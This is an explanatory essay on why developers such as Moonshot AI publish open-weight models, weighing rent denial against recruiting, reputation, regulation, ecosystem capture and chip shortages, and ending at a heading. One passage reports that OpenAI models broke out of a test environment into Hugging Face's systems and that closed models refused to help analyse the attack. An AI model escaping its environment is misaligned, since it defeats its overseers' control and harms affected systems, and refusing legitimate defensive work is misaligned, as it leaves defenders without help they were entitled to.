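# Judging Whether an Open AI Release Is Meant to Deny Rivals Their Profits

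## What it would mean to release a model in order to deny rivals their profits

A trained large language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model can write useful text and code. Anyone who has the file can run or modify the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models closed, which means they hold the weights on their own servers and sell access by subscription or by the amount of text processed. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

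It is puzzling that developers give away models that are expensive to train. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) cites an estimate of around $200 million for training a frontier open-weight model in 2026, and a developer who releases the model openly can no longer charge everyone who uses it. Some observers attribute the choice to recruiting, reputation, principle, regulation or the wish to win over programmers. Others think the developer is behind, cannot hope to earn the large profits that come with having the best model, and publishes so that the leaders cannot earn them either. People who offer this last explanation often mean quite different things by it.

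### One release: Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company founded in 2023, launched its model Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. At first, customers could use it only through Moonshot's own service, and demand was so high that the company stopped taking new subscribers within three days. On 27 July, Moonshot published the weights, a 1.56-terabyte download according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026).

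K3 was close to the frontier, meaning the level of the most capable models available at the time. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that in Moonshot's own tests, K3 generally scored above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but below Claude Fable 5 and, on some tests, GPT-5.6 Sol. That makes Moonshot a laggard, in the neutral sense of a company behind the leaders. The distance to the leaders is the capability gap, and its size depends on the test. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* reports that K3 was about 12% behind Opus 4.8 on one coding benchmark and only tenth on a test of longer practical tasks.

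A model that anyone can download still comes with a licence that sets conditions on its use. The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page lets anyone use, change and resell the model without paying, subject to two main conditions. A company that sells outsiders access to language models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if its group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. Very large products must display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to purely internal use. Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), another Chinese developer, released GLM-5.2 under the much looser MIT licence, which requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. Both models are open-weight. Open source is a stricter standard that also requires code and information about how the developer trained the model.

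K3's weights are free to download, but few people will run the model on their own machines because it is so large. Most will pay a hosting provider, a company that runs the model on its own computers and sells access. Hosts range from Amazon Web Services to small specialist clouds, and Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every host exceeds it. On the day of the release, Willison found seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. Most charged Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

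### How a free model limits what a leader can charge

Economists use "rent" to mean profit above what a competitive market would allow. A seller earns it only while nobody else offers a close substitute, so keeping a model closed is valuable. RedMonk describes staying closed as partly a way to create scarcity to sell.

Some invented numbers show how an open release reduces a leader's rent. Suppose the leader's model does a certain kind of coding job that is worth $30 to the customer and costs $5 to run, including an ordinary return on the hardware. If customers have no substitute, the leader can charge close to $30. On 100 million jobs a year, that leaves about $2.5 billion above running costs. Training costs $1 billion a year, again including an ordinary return, and the remaining $1.5 billion or so is rent.

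Now a laggard publishes a model that makes a few more mistakes, so that its work on the same job is worth $24. It also costs $5 to run, and because any host can offer it, competition among hosts keeps their price near $5. A customer who uses it comes out $19 ahead. The leader has to leave that customer at least as well off, so it can charge no more than $11. In general:

leader's highest price = hosts' price for the open model + (value of the leader's work − value of the open model's work)

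| Open model on offer | Value of its work | Hosts' price | Leader's highest price | Left above running costs | Left after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | $30 | $2.5bn | $1.5bn |
| Far behind | $10 | $5 | $25 | $2.0bn | $1.0bn |
| Close behind | $24 | $5 | $11 | $0.6bn | −$0.4bn |
| Close behind, hosts pay the developer $3 a job | $24 | $8 | $14 | $0.9bn | −$0.1bn |
| Equal | $30 | $5 | $5 | $0 | −$1.0bn |

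The open model can do this damage even if it is worse than the leader's. The leader can also lose more than its rent. At $11 a job, it still covers its running costs but can no longer pay for training, so this is the row that matters to anyone hoping to slow a rival's research. A licence that charges hosts a fee reduces the damage, because the leader can raise its own price by whatever part of the fee hosts pass on to customers.

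The table treats all customers and all jobs as alike, and it leaves out the difficulty of switching and the extra work that lower prices would attract. Real customers choose different models for different jobs. A Los Angeles entrepreneur told Liu (2026), in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, that GLM-5.2 matched Claude on around 70% of day-to-day work. An investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) expected open models eventually to handle 95% of business queries. On the remaining jobs, where the cheap model fails and its work is worth nothing, it no longer limits the leader's price, so the leader can charge as before.

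If this is right, prices should fall first on a leader's cheapest models. Something like that happened three days after Moonshot published K3's weights. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, by 80% and that of the mid-range Terra by 20%, while The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* notes that the price of the flagship, Sol, stayed the same. But OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* (2026) attributes the cuts to lower running costs, and Sol's customers got faster service instead. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions both the efficiency gains and the pressure from cheap Chinese models. Both probably contributed, but the prices alone don't show how much each mattered.

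A closed competitor can also force prices down by charging less. Publishing the weights differs in two ways. The developer cannot take them back, so it gives up the option of raising the price once the rival has weakened. It also no longer needs enough computers to serve every customer, because others can run the model. Moonshot had run out of computing capacity within three days of launching K3, and K3 could not have limited rivals' prices if customers had been unable to get it.

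### Three reasons to welcome a rival's loss

The simplest motive is spite, where a developer may want a rival to earn less and seek nothing further. The programmer Joel Spolsky gave an example in Joel on Software's *Strategy Letter V* (2002). Giving away software made some sense for Sun Microsystems, which made its money from hardware, but Sun also promoted Java, which let the same program run on anybody's machine and so made Sun's own machines easier to replace. Spolsky attributed this to loathing of Microsoft, and to strategies "based on anger rather than self-interest". The sign of spite is a willingness to accept losses to hurt a rival and get nothing back. That is probably rare in companies with investors to satisfy, but a government that cares about its rank among nations might be more willing to do it.

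Another reason to deny rivals their profits is to leave them less money for research. Leading developers count on future sales to repay what they spend on training. If prices fall, they earn less, their next model arrives later or is weaker, and the developer that is behind has time to catch up. Kotasthane and colleagues give this as one of five explanations for Chinese open releases. Peter Burns, in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Economic Warfare & Chinese AI*, adds that a collapse in margins does real damage in the middle of the build-out, but would be a sign of a maturing industry if it came in 2032, after American companies had earned back their investment.

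Each step in that chain can fail. The blogger bturtel, in *Flooding the AI Frontier*, doubts that the plan could work against technology giants with large reserves and large incomes from other businesses. Investors may also keep funding research that sales no longer cover. And if Moonshot gives up revenue to slow Anthropic down, every other developer chasing Anthropic benefits as much as Moonshot does, and can study K3's weights as well. Caixin Global's *The real flaw in China's AI strategy* (2026) makes the same complaint, that open release subsidises the releaser's direct competitors. Cutting off a rival's revenue is therefore a more natural aim for a state, which gains whichever of its companies catches up, than for a single startup.

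Or the developer may want models to be cheap because it buys them or sells something that goes with them. Spolsky's essay is mainly about this motive. Two products are complements if people buy them together, like cars and petrol. Demand for a product rises when the price of its complement falls, so a company benefits from pushing the price of its complements down towards what Spolsky calls the commodity price, the level that sellers of indistinguishable goods reach when they compete. IBM documented the connections inside its personal computer so that anyone could make add-in parts, and cheap parts sold more PCs. Microsoft kept the right to license its operating system to other PC makers. PCs became cheap and hard to make money on, people bought more of them, and nearly every one needed an operating system from Microsoft.

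Chips and cloud computing are complements of AI models. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, Nvidia is interested in open models mainly because it wants to sell more chips, and pressure on Anthropic's prices is a consequence. Kotasthane and colleagues report that Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, which runs China's largest cloud business, has said that open source benefits the company by driving demand for AI and for the computing that goes with it. A company that puts models into its own products also wants them to be cheap, because they are one of its costs.

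From outside, these cases look alike, because in each one a good model is released for free and the leader's prices come under pressure. To distinguish them, suppose a government paid the leader a grant covering every dollar it lost to the open release. Prices would still fall, so Nvidia, Alibaba and the company buying models for its products would get everything they wanted. A developer hoping to deprive the leader of research money would gain nothing, and neither would one acting out of spite. Strictly speaking, only the last two are cases of rent denial, since only they need the leader to end up poorer.

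### Effect and intent

The price arithmetic above doesn't depend on why the laggard published. A university that released an equally good model purely for the love of science would put the same ceiling on the leader's price. Every good open release lowers what rivals can charge, so showing that one did so is almost no help in judging its purpose. It is easy to mistake this effect for a motive. Kotasthane and colleagues present the attack on American revenue as a motive, but the passage mostly describes how open models reduce pricing power, which would be true whatever the motive.

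Spolsky ran into the same difficulty in his Joel on Software essay. He explains Netscape's decision to open its web browser as a clever move to make browsers a commodity, then concedes that Netscape's management may not have known what it was doing. In that case, its programmers "only coincidentally came up with a scheme which serves their strategy". If an outsider can wrongly credit a company with a plan to benefit itself, an outsider can also wrongly credit it with a plan to harm someone else.

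The opposite mistake is also possible, because a release meant to hurt rivals may not hurt them much. Liu reports OpenRouter figures for the month to August 2026 in which Chinese models held eight of the top ten places by volume. Yet Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly thirty categories of task. Customers were sending the Chinese models a lot of cheap work and paying American companies for the rest. That limits the damage so far, but it doesn't show what the Chinese developers intended.

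### Would it have happened anyway?

The test for any release is therefore whether the developer would have published on the same terms if its rivals had lost nothing by it. The imaginary grant makes this condition precise. The developer keeps every benefit that reaches it directly, including attention, recruits, cloud sales and customers won from the leader, but the leader is no poorer. Those customers have to be included, or every successful product would count as sabotage. Antitrust law has a similar test, called the no-economic-sense test, for whether conduct would be profitable if it did not weaken competitors.

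"On the same terms" matters because a developer decides how to publish a model as well as whether to. Without the prospect of hurting rivals, it might still have published, but waited six months, released only a smaller model, or charged hosts a fee.

Motives are nearly always mixed, so a yes or no answer about them is too much to expect. Interconnected reports that Moonshot's first Kimi model, which was closed, attracted so little interest that the company opened the later ones. Moonshot was also short of computers, and other companies could use theirs to offer K3 to customers it couldn't serve. It needed revenue too, and wrote a licence to bring some in. According to Kotasthane and colleagues, when an interviewer asked Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, in August 2025 whether publishing weights was a matter of belief or of market manoeuvring, he acknowledged both. The people involved may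 also want different things. Researchers may want credit, investors may want growth, and officials who helped with funding may want something else.

The useful question is which motive was decisive, meaning that without it the developer would not have released the model, or would have released it later or on tighter terms. The decisive motive need not be the strongest. Suppose publishing costs a developer $100 million in lost sales. It expects to gain $60 million from visibility and recruits, $50 million from users who later buy other services, and $20 million from slowing a rival's research. The total is $130 million, so it publishes, and it would still publish without the gain from harming the rival, because the other two come to $110 million. If the visibility and recruits are worth only $45 million, the total is $115 million and the developer still publishes. But without the harm to the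 rival the total would be $95 million, and it would keep the weights private. The smallest motive is now decisive, although the developer wants to harm its rival no more than before. So neither proof that a founder wanted to hurt OpenAI nor proof that the founder had other good reasons to publish would settle whether the wish to hurt OpenAI was decisive.

A release may also have no single decisive motive. Kotasthane and colleagues call China's open-weight strategy "overdetermined", meaning it has more independent reasons behind it than it needs. Where that is true of a particular release, the wish to deny rivals their rent can be real and still make no difference to the decision to publish. Whether that motive was decisive matters most for predicting what the developer will do next. A developer that would not have published without the prospect of rivals' losses has good reason to stop once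 it earns rents of its own, while one that published for other reasons may continue.

### Who holds which view

Burns, in the Irregular Warfare Initiative essay, states the rent-denial reading most plainly: instead of racing American companies to the frontier, China "removes the profit that makes reaching it worthwhile". Wu (2026), in *Are the US' AI models better than China's?*, similarly describes China as thinning the margins of premium AI with models that are good enough and cheap enough. Shao and Graylin (2026), in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China*, reject both this reading and the accusation that China is "dumping" models. They see private companies adapting to a chip shortage, with no grand strategy behind them. A report led by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds a deliberate state strategy, but one meant to create lasting foreign dependence on Chinese technology.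 USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper for a commission that advises Congress, stresses wide adoption and the faster improvement that follows from it.

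## The other reasons to give a model away, and what each predicts

If hurting rivals was not the deciding reason to publish a model such as K3 or GLM-5.2, something else must have made up for the lost sales. Observers usually name recruiting, research reputation, belief in openness, regulation or ecosystem capture, which means getting developers to build on a model so that they later buy the releaser's other products or follow its standards. A sixth explanation, which deserves more attention than it gets, is that the developer has too few computers to serve its customers, many of whom would not use a service hosted in China anyway. Outsiders can't see motives, so they have to judge from the licence, the model's size, the accompanying papers and code, and the release date.

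Rent denial should produce a distinct kind of release. A developer that wants to push down a leader's prices needs a model good enough to replace the leader's on paid work, and it would let hosting providers sell access without charging them a fee. It wouldn't need to explain how it trained the model, because customers can use the weights without knowing. It might also release the model just after a rival's launch or just before a rival sells shares.

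### Recruiting

Many researchers want other people to see their work. An employer that allows this may be able to hire them for less, or hire better researchers for the same pay, so releasing a model openly can benefit the employer even if nobody pays for the model.

The economist Scott Stern tested whether scientists give up pay for the freedom to publish. Comparing salaries between companies can give the wrong answer, because companies that encourage publication may also hire the ablest people, who earn more wherever they go. Suppose a biologist turns down $120,000 from a company that forbids publishing and takes $100,000 from one that allows it. The freedom to publish costs her $20,000 a year. But if the first company then hires a less able biologist for $90,000, comparing the two salaries would suggest that the freedom raises pay. So in a study published in 2004, Stern collected the offers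 that postdoctoral biologists had received before they chose a job, and compared offers made to the same person. The jobs with more room for science paid less. This held when he left out academic jobs, but it appeared only when he compared each person's offers with one another.

These were early-career biologists more than twenty years ago. Researchers at leading AI companies can expect far more money. That might make them less willing to give up pay to publish papers, because they would lose more, or more willing, because they can afford to. Scientists also differ in how much they would give up, so an average is a poor guide to the few dozen people a developer most wants to hire.

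A bigger difficulty in using the result to explain open weights is that an AI developer can let its researchers publish papers and still keep the weights, just as a drug company can let its biologists publish and still sell the drug. Recruiting would then explain why the developer publishes papers, but not why it would release the weights.

Lerner and Tirole (2002), two economists who studied why programmers write open-source software for free, argue that contributors build a reputation with future employers. The effect is stronger when outsiders can see who did what, how hard the task was and how well it turned out. IBM and other companies hired many of the people who had worked on the Apache web server. Outsiders can learn much less about contributors from weights than from code, because nobody can tell from a terabyte of numbers which team members were talented. If a developer releases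 a model to attract recruits, we should therefore expect it to name the contributors, explain their methods and release training code. A small model would be enough to demonstrate their skill.

A company that makes its key employees visible also risks losing them to competitors. Lerner and Tirole cite Apple, which stopped crediting its main programmers partly for this reason.

Releasing weights helps with recruiting in one respect, because outsiders modify the model and publish the results, which lets the developer see who does good work. But that is a reason to publish a model that is easy to modify, and a 1.56-terabyte download is not. The recruiting benefit also doesn't depend on what rivals charge, so a developer looking for recruits can just as well publish a specialised research model that competes with nothing on sale, whereas a developer aiming at rent denial would have no reason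 to.

### Research reputation

Investors, customers and officials also pay attention to a developer's standing. The founders of Sun, Netscape and Red Hat had all shown their talent in open source, which Lerner and Tirole take as evidence that such work makes it easier to raise venture capital. An unknown company that keeps its model closed may stay obscure, as Moonshot found with its first model.

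This kind of reputation depends on other people confirming that the model is good, which they can sometimes do without downloading it. On 23 July 2026 British and American government testing bodies released a joint evaluation that found K3's hacking abilities well below those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Moonshot published the weights four days later. People can also benchmark a closed model by paying for access. So a technical paper and a working service provide much of the reputation that people attribute to open weights.

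Releasing the weights also lets a model be ranked among open models, where it has fewer competitors. K3 came only tenth on one test of practical tasks but was still among the best open models in the world. A developer that wants this kind of attention has to publish a large, strong model before somebody else's overtakes it. Rent denial also calls for a strong model and a prompt release, so we can't distinguish the two motives by the model's size or how quickly it was released.

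The paper is more informative, because a developer seeking scientific credit has to explain what it did. The licence can also help distinguish the two motives, because charging large hosts doesn't hurt a developer's reputation as long as researchers can use the model freely, but it works against a plan to undercut the leader.

### Belief in openness

Some people think that powerful models should be public in the way that scientific results are. For them the release is the goal, and the company need not profit from it. Convictions like this have moved programmers before. Lerner and Tirole trace the free-software movement partly to Richard Stallman's frustration when Xerox would not release the source code of a printer program that Stallman wanted to improve. (They also think that self-interest explains a good deal of what programmers have done since.)

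In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Closed frontier models refused on security grounds to help Hugging Face analyse the attack, so the company used open models it could run itself, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Someone could sincerely conclude from this that defenders need models that no supplier can switch off.

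Sincere belief in openness is hard to see from outside, but it should show in choices that bring the developer no advantage. A believer would publish the training code and information about the data, and would release models for tasks on which no rival makes money. The believer would also choose a permissive licence and not tighten it as the company's prospects improved. RedMonk finds that OpenAI, Meta, Moonshot and Alibaba have all changed their terms from one model to the next. That doesn't prove nobody there believes in openness, since a believer might hold back a particular model as too dangerous, but danger doesn't explain a clause that makes large hosts strike a deal.

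A developer who wants everyone to have the model and one who wants to drive down the leader's prices would both let hosts sell it without a fee, so the licence doesn't show whether the motive is belief or rent denial. Whether the developer releases its training data is a better clue, because customers don't need the data to leave the leader.

### Lighter duties under European and American rules

A developer may also publish a model to get easier treatment from governments. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places duties on anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, but waives three of them for models under a free and open-source licence. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of such a model need not keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative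 in the EU if it is based elsewhere. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

A developer can easily forfeit the exemption. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), the licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. These terms would disqualify it:

- a limit to research or other non-commercial use
- a ban on redistribution
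- a further licence once a product passes some number of users
- a separate commercial licence for particular uses

A developer counts as making money from the model if it charges only above a certain scale or offers the model only through its own paid website. It can still pass the test if it asks for credit, requires modified versions to carry the same terms, restricts dangerous uses in proportion to the risk, or sells optional support or a premium version. GLM-5.2's MIT licence appears to pass, but K3's licence appears to fail because it has a separate agreement for larger hosts.

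Near the frontier, though, the licence makes no difference to these duties. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as having capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a hundred times the level at which the Commission generally starts to treat a model as general-purpose. A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model lacks these capabilities, but that argument is awkward if it has just advertised the model as a rival to Anthropic's.

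Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that breach these duties up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal questions three weeks later. But the exemption saves only paperwork, which costs little compared with training a model. At most, it could plausibly tip the choice of licence for a small or medium-sized model that the developer was inclined to publish anyway. One would then expect permissive terms, public documentation of the model's architecture and use, and a training run that stays below the threshold. A developer practising rent denial might choose the same terms, but it would want the most capable model it could make.

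American policy also gives American developers a reason to publish their weights. In early August 2026 the White House showed the leading companies a framework for testing models before release. According to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, companies submit models voluntarily, and the framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Open-weight models may be included later if their capabilities jump. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) adds that nothing in the framework restricts open models after release. So an American developer could, for now, avoid a government review by publishing its weights. This can't explain the releases by Moonshot or Z.ai, because the framework doesn't apply to Chinese developers whether they publish or not.

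### The July 2026 dispute over Chinese models

Regulatory positioning can also mean winning allies. If enough companies depend on a developer's model, they will object when a government tries to ban it. Something like this happened after Moonshot released K3, whether or not the company planned it.

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 20 July that K3 had revived efforts within the administration to keep Chinese models out of American companies. Officials had considered several measures the year before. One was to put Chinese developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would in effect bar Americans from accessing their models without a government licence. Another would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Colleagues who feared that regulation would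 stifle innovation had blocked all the measures, but some of those colleagues had since left. In the same week, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's model Fable by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions.

Nvidia and 24 other organisations replied on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights spare businesses from paying frontier prices for every task, increase competition, and free customers from depending on a single supplier. They conceded that nobody can recall weights after release, but asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* observed that none of the signatories sold a closed frontier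 model, though Meta, which signed, had kept its Muse Spark model closed.

Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, signed over the following weekend. Microsoft's updated copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 names by 3 August. Anthropic did not sign, and in its reply it denied ever having called for a ban on open-weight models. It asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

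After the outcry, the administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. It had considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting. As of 20 November, officials had still imposed no restrictions, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). They were considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, in the hope of discouraging it.

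Some of the signatories had a direct interest in the outcome. DoorDash signed, and its co-founder has said the company sends some internal tasks to Kimi. Replit, which sells a programming tool built on other companies' models, had been testing K3 and liked it. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, finds a business interest behind everyone who spoke up. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, and OpenAI may not want officials deciding which models a company can offer. A signature is therefore weak evidence of belief in openness, especially since signing requires no sacrifice. The New York Times reported that OpenAI had itself pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals.

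The episode does show that popularity among American companies gives a Chinese developer some protection. A developer seeking that protection would make its model easy for those companies to adopt and get it to them before any ban, much as it would if it wanted to take revenue from OpenAI. But the two aims conflict once leading American developers start losing money to the release, because the more they lose, the stronger the pressure for a ban. A developer mainly worried about access to the American market therefore has a reason to limit those losses.

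### Ecosystem capture

The letter's signatories included many companies that gain from cheap models in general. Ecosystem capture is a narrower aim, because the developer wants people to build on its own model in particular. Lerner and Tirole set out when it makes sense for a company to open code that it could have sold. The release has to raise its profit on some complement, and the gain has to exceed what the company gives up:

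extra profit on the complement > profit the model would have earned if kept closed

Suppose that publishing a model would bring any developer an extra $200 million from cloud customers but end whatever the model could earn if kept closed. A leader whose closed model earns $1.5 billion would lose $1.3 billion by publishing it, while a laggard whose closed model could earn only $50 million would gain $150 million. Lerner and Tirole conclude that a company is most tempted to open its product when it is too small to compete in the product's own market, or has fallen behind the leader and is about to disappear from that market. In a formal model by Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes, where opening a product lets users improve it but also creates a free competitor, firms with lower-quality products are also generally more willing to open some of their technology.

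Laggards publish their models while leaders don't, but this pattern is almost useless for telling whether the laggards are trying to spoil the leaders' business. In Lerner and Tirole's account, the same pattern appears even if nobody cares what the leader earns, because the laggard has less to lose by publishing.

Netscape's experience shows how ecosystem capture can fail. The company opened part of its browser's code in 1998 and received only about two dozen contributions from outside developers in the first year. The code was too tangled for outsiders to work on one part at a time. Netscape's first proposed licence would also have let it make their work proprietary, and people hesitate to build on something that its owner may take back. A developer that has learnt from this can be expected to offer a licence that builders trust, good tools and documentation, models in several sizes, and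 regular updates.

Alibaba's Qwen family has attracted builders. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen models by August 2026. The count doesn't show how many of those builders went on to buy anything from Alibaba.

Xu and colleagues study what a developer should do about customers who may later leave. In the first of two periods, an established developer sets a fee and decides how much to publish, and a customer adapts the developer's model for its own product, such as a coding assistant. In the second, a rival offers another model and the customer decides whether to switch. By then the customer has learnt the first model's quirks, which makes staying easier. But the tools and information that the first developer published also help the customer adapt the rival's model, so publishing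 them makes it easier to leave.

Some invented numbers, simpler than the original mathematics, show the trade-off. Suppose adapting either model from scratch in the second period would cost the customer $1 million. Experience saves the customer $200,000 if it stays, and the published material saves it $500,000 if it leaves, so it leaves. The developer could have kept the customer by publishing less, so that the material saved a switcher under $200,000. Or it could have cut its fee in the first period to encourage heavier use. If that had raised the value of experience to $400,000, the developer could have published about twice as much and still kept the customer.

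Which of these pays best depends on how much customers learn from using the model:

| How much customers learn | Fee | Openness | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little ("Harvest") | High | Full | The customer leaves |
| More ("Defend") | High | Restricted | The customer stays |
| A great deal ("Dominate") | Low | Greater, but still partial | The customer stays |

In this model, a developer publishes everything only when it has given up on keeping the customer. One that wants to capture an ecosystem should publish a lot, charge little, and hold something back. By contrast, a developer aiming at rent denial doesn't care if customers switch between open models, as long as they stop paying the leader.

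Xu and colleagues' model fits Chinese open releases only loosely. Their developer collects a fee on every use, while one that publishes under the MIT licence can earn only from hosting or from other products. Their developer is also defending customers it already has, while Moonshot is trying to win new ones. Lock-in may also be weak in practice. Xu and colleagues show in an extension that a developer finds it harder to keep customers who can carry their experience over to another model, and they mention that the coding tool Cursor already combines models from several developers. This is also some reason to doubt the fear, common in Washington, that China is using open models to make American companies dependent, since a company that can easily change models isn't very dependent.

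### Too few chips, and customers who won't send data to China

All the explanations so far assume that the developer could have sold access to everyone who wanted it, but Moonshot couldn't do that with K3. Suppose customers want a developer's model to do 100 million jobs a year, each job brings a profit of $3, and the developer has enough computers for only 20 million. If it keeps the weights private, it makes $60 million. If it publishes them, hosts can do the other 80 million jobs, and charging the hosts $1 a job brings in another $80 million. Even without a fee, the developer loses little as long as hosts don't undercut it on the jobs it does itself. Most of K3's first hosts didn't undercut Moonshot.

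American export controls make the shortage worse for Chinese developers. According to DW, Chinese companies responded to American limits on advanced chips by turning to open models built on "good enough" technology. In November 2026 the United States also issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced chips (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). These rules threaten one way around the shortage. Chinese developers are therefore likely to be short of computing power, but this is only circumstantial evidence that they publish their models because of the shortage.

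The evidence on customers is more direct. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American providers, to keep its data separate. Thomson Reuters, which owns the news agency, substantially retrained Alibaba's Qwen and runs it entirely on its own infrastructure, according to AsiaOne. Neither company would likely have sent the same data to a server in China. A Chinese developer that keeps its model closed therefore misses out on many foreign customers, so it gives up very little by publishing weights that those customers can run elsewhere.

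A developer could solve either problem without publishing the weights, by licensing them privately to a few American cloud companies, as closed developers do. But a private deal needs a willing partner, and in July officials in Washington were discussing whether to forbid such partnerships. If the weights are public under a permissive licence, a host needs nobody's agreement. K3's licence gives up some of this advantage because most hosts have to sign an agreement.

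If a shortage of computers is the decisive reason for the release, the developer should publish the full-sized model it can't serve, around the time its own computers fill up. It should explain how to run the model efficiently, ask hosts for a share of the revenue, and ask nothing of companies that run the model in-house. The large model and the early date would fit rent denial equally well, but the fee fits it badly. A sudden supply of chips would remove the developer's need for other people's computers without reducing the incentive to target the leader's profits.

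### Telling the motives apart

Each row of the table describes what a developer would tend to do if the motive in that row were decisive. Where an entry matches the one for rent denial, finding it in a real release doesn't help distinguish the two motives.

| Decisive motive | Licence | Model | Papers and code | Timing | Best clue that it isn't rent denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent denial | No fee for hosts | Close to the leader's, cheap to run | Not needed | Set by a rival's launch or share sale | – |
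| Recruiting | Free to experiment with | Small is enough | Named authors, methods, training code | Soon after the research | Models that compete with nothing on sale |
| Research reputation | Free for researchers; a host fee does no harm | Best among open models | Detailed paper | Before another open model overtakes it | New methods explained in full |
| Belief in openness | Permissive | All sizes | Training code and data | No delay, whatever rivals do | Publishing data; staying open when ahead |
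| Regulation: EU exemption | No fees, user limits or separate commercial licences | Below the systemic-risk level | Architecture and usage information | By the European launch | A modest model on permissive terms |
| Regulation: allies against a ban | Free for companies building products | Useful to American businesses | Help with adapting it | Before restrictions arrive | Care not to hurt American leaders too much |
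| Ecosystem capture | Free to build on | Several sizes | Tools and guides, with something held back | Regular updates | A paid product that users need later |
| Shortage of chips and trust | Fee for hosts, free for in-house use | Full-sized | Instructions for running it efficiently | When the developer's own computers fill up | The host fee; less openness once chips are plentiful |

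## Weighing what developers say in public and in private

The table leaves out what the people who decided on a release said about their reasons, which is the most obvious evidence. Executives often talk about openness, but most of what they say is weak evidence of their motive, because they would say it whatever their motive was.

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favors one explanation over another. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is true. Suppose that 95% of developers who publish because they believe in openness write an essay praising it, and that 90% of those who publish to deny rivals their profits do the same. The ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, so the essay should hardly change anyone's mind. Now suppose that 20% of the developers trying to deny rivals their profits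 leave an internal message about doing so, compared with 1% of the believers. Finding such a message gives a ratio of 20 in favor of profit denial. An observer who had thought the two explanations equally likely should now give profit denial a probability of about 95%.

### Which statements tell the most

These are the main kinds of statement, starting with the most informative:

| Statement | What makes it informative | How it can mislead |
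|---|---|---|
| Private message before the decision | The writer wants colleagues to act on it and doesn't expect outsiders to read it | The writer may pick whatever argument will persuade those colleagues |
| Prospectus or other securities filing | Investors can sue over false or missing facts | Lawyers write it, and nobody can easily prove a stated motive false |
| Call with investors | Securities law applies, and analysts ask awkward questions | Executives want generosity to sound profitable |
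| Interview | The interviewer can press for an answer | The speaker chooses the interviewer |
| Public essay | The author is on record and can be held to it | The author is addressing recruits, customers and governments at once |

Timing matters as well as privacy, because a message written before a decision may have influenced it, while one written afterwards may only justify it. For example, Elon Musk sued OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission. Heath, in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes a diary from the evidence in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wondered what would take him to $1 billion. Questioned under oath in 2025, Brockman said that the mission had been his primary consideration and money a secondary one. The diary shows that he was thinking about money, but it doesn't show which motive mattered more to him. For that we have only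 his testimony, and by then he had every reason to put the mission first.

A statement is also stronger evidence if it harms the person making it. People seldom invent embarrassing things about themselves, so such a statement is probably true. American courts generally exclude second-hand statements, but one exception is for statements so damaging that a reasonable person would make them only if they were true.

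Whether a statement damages a developer depends on who hears it. A chief executive who tells a regulator that a free model will ruin a competitor invites an antitrust case, but the same statement might please an investor.

### Altman's email of October 2022

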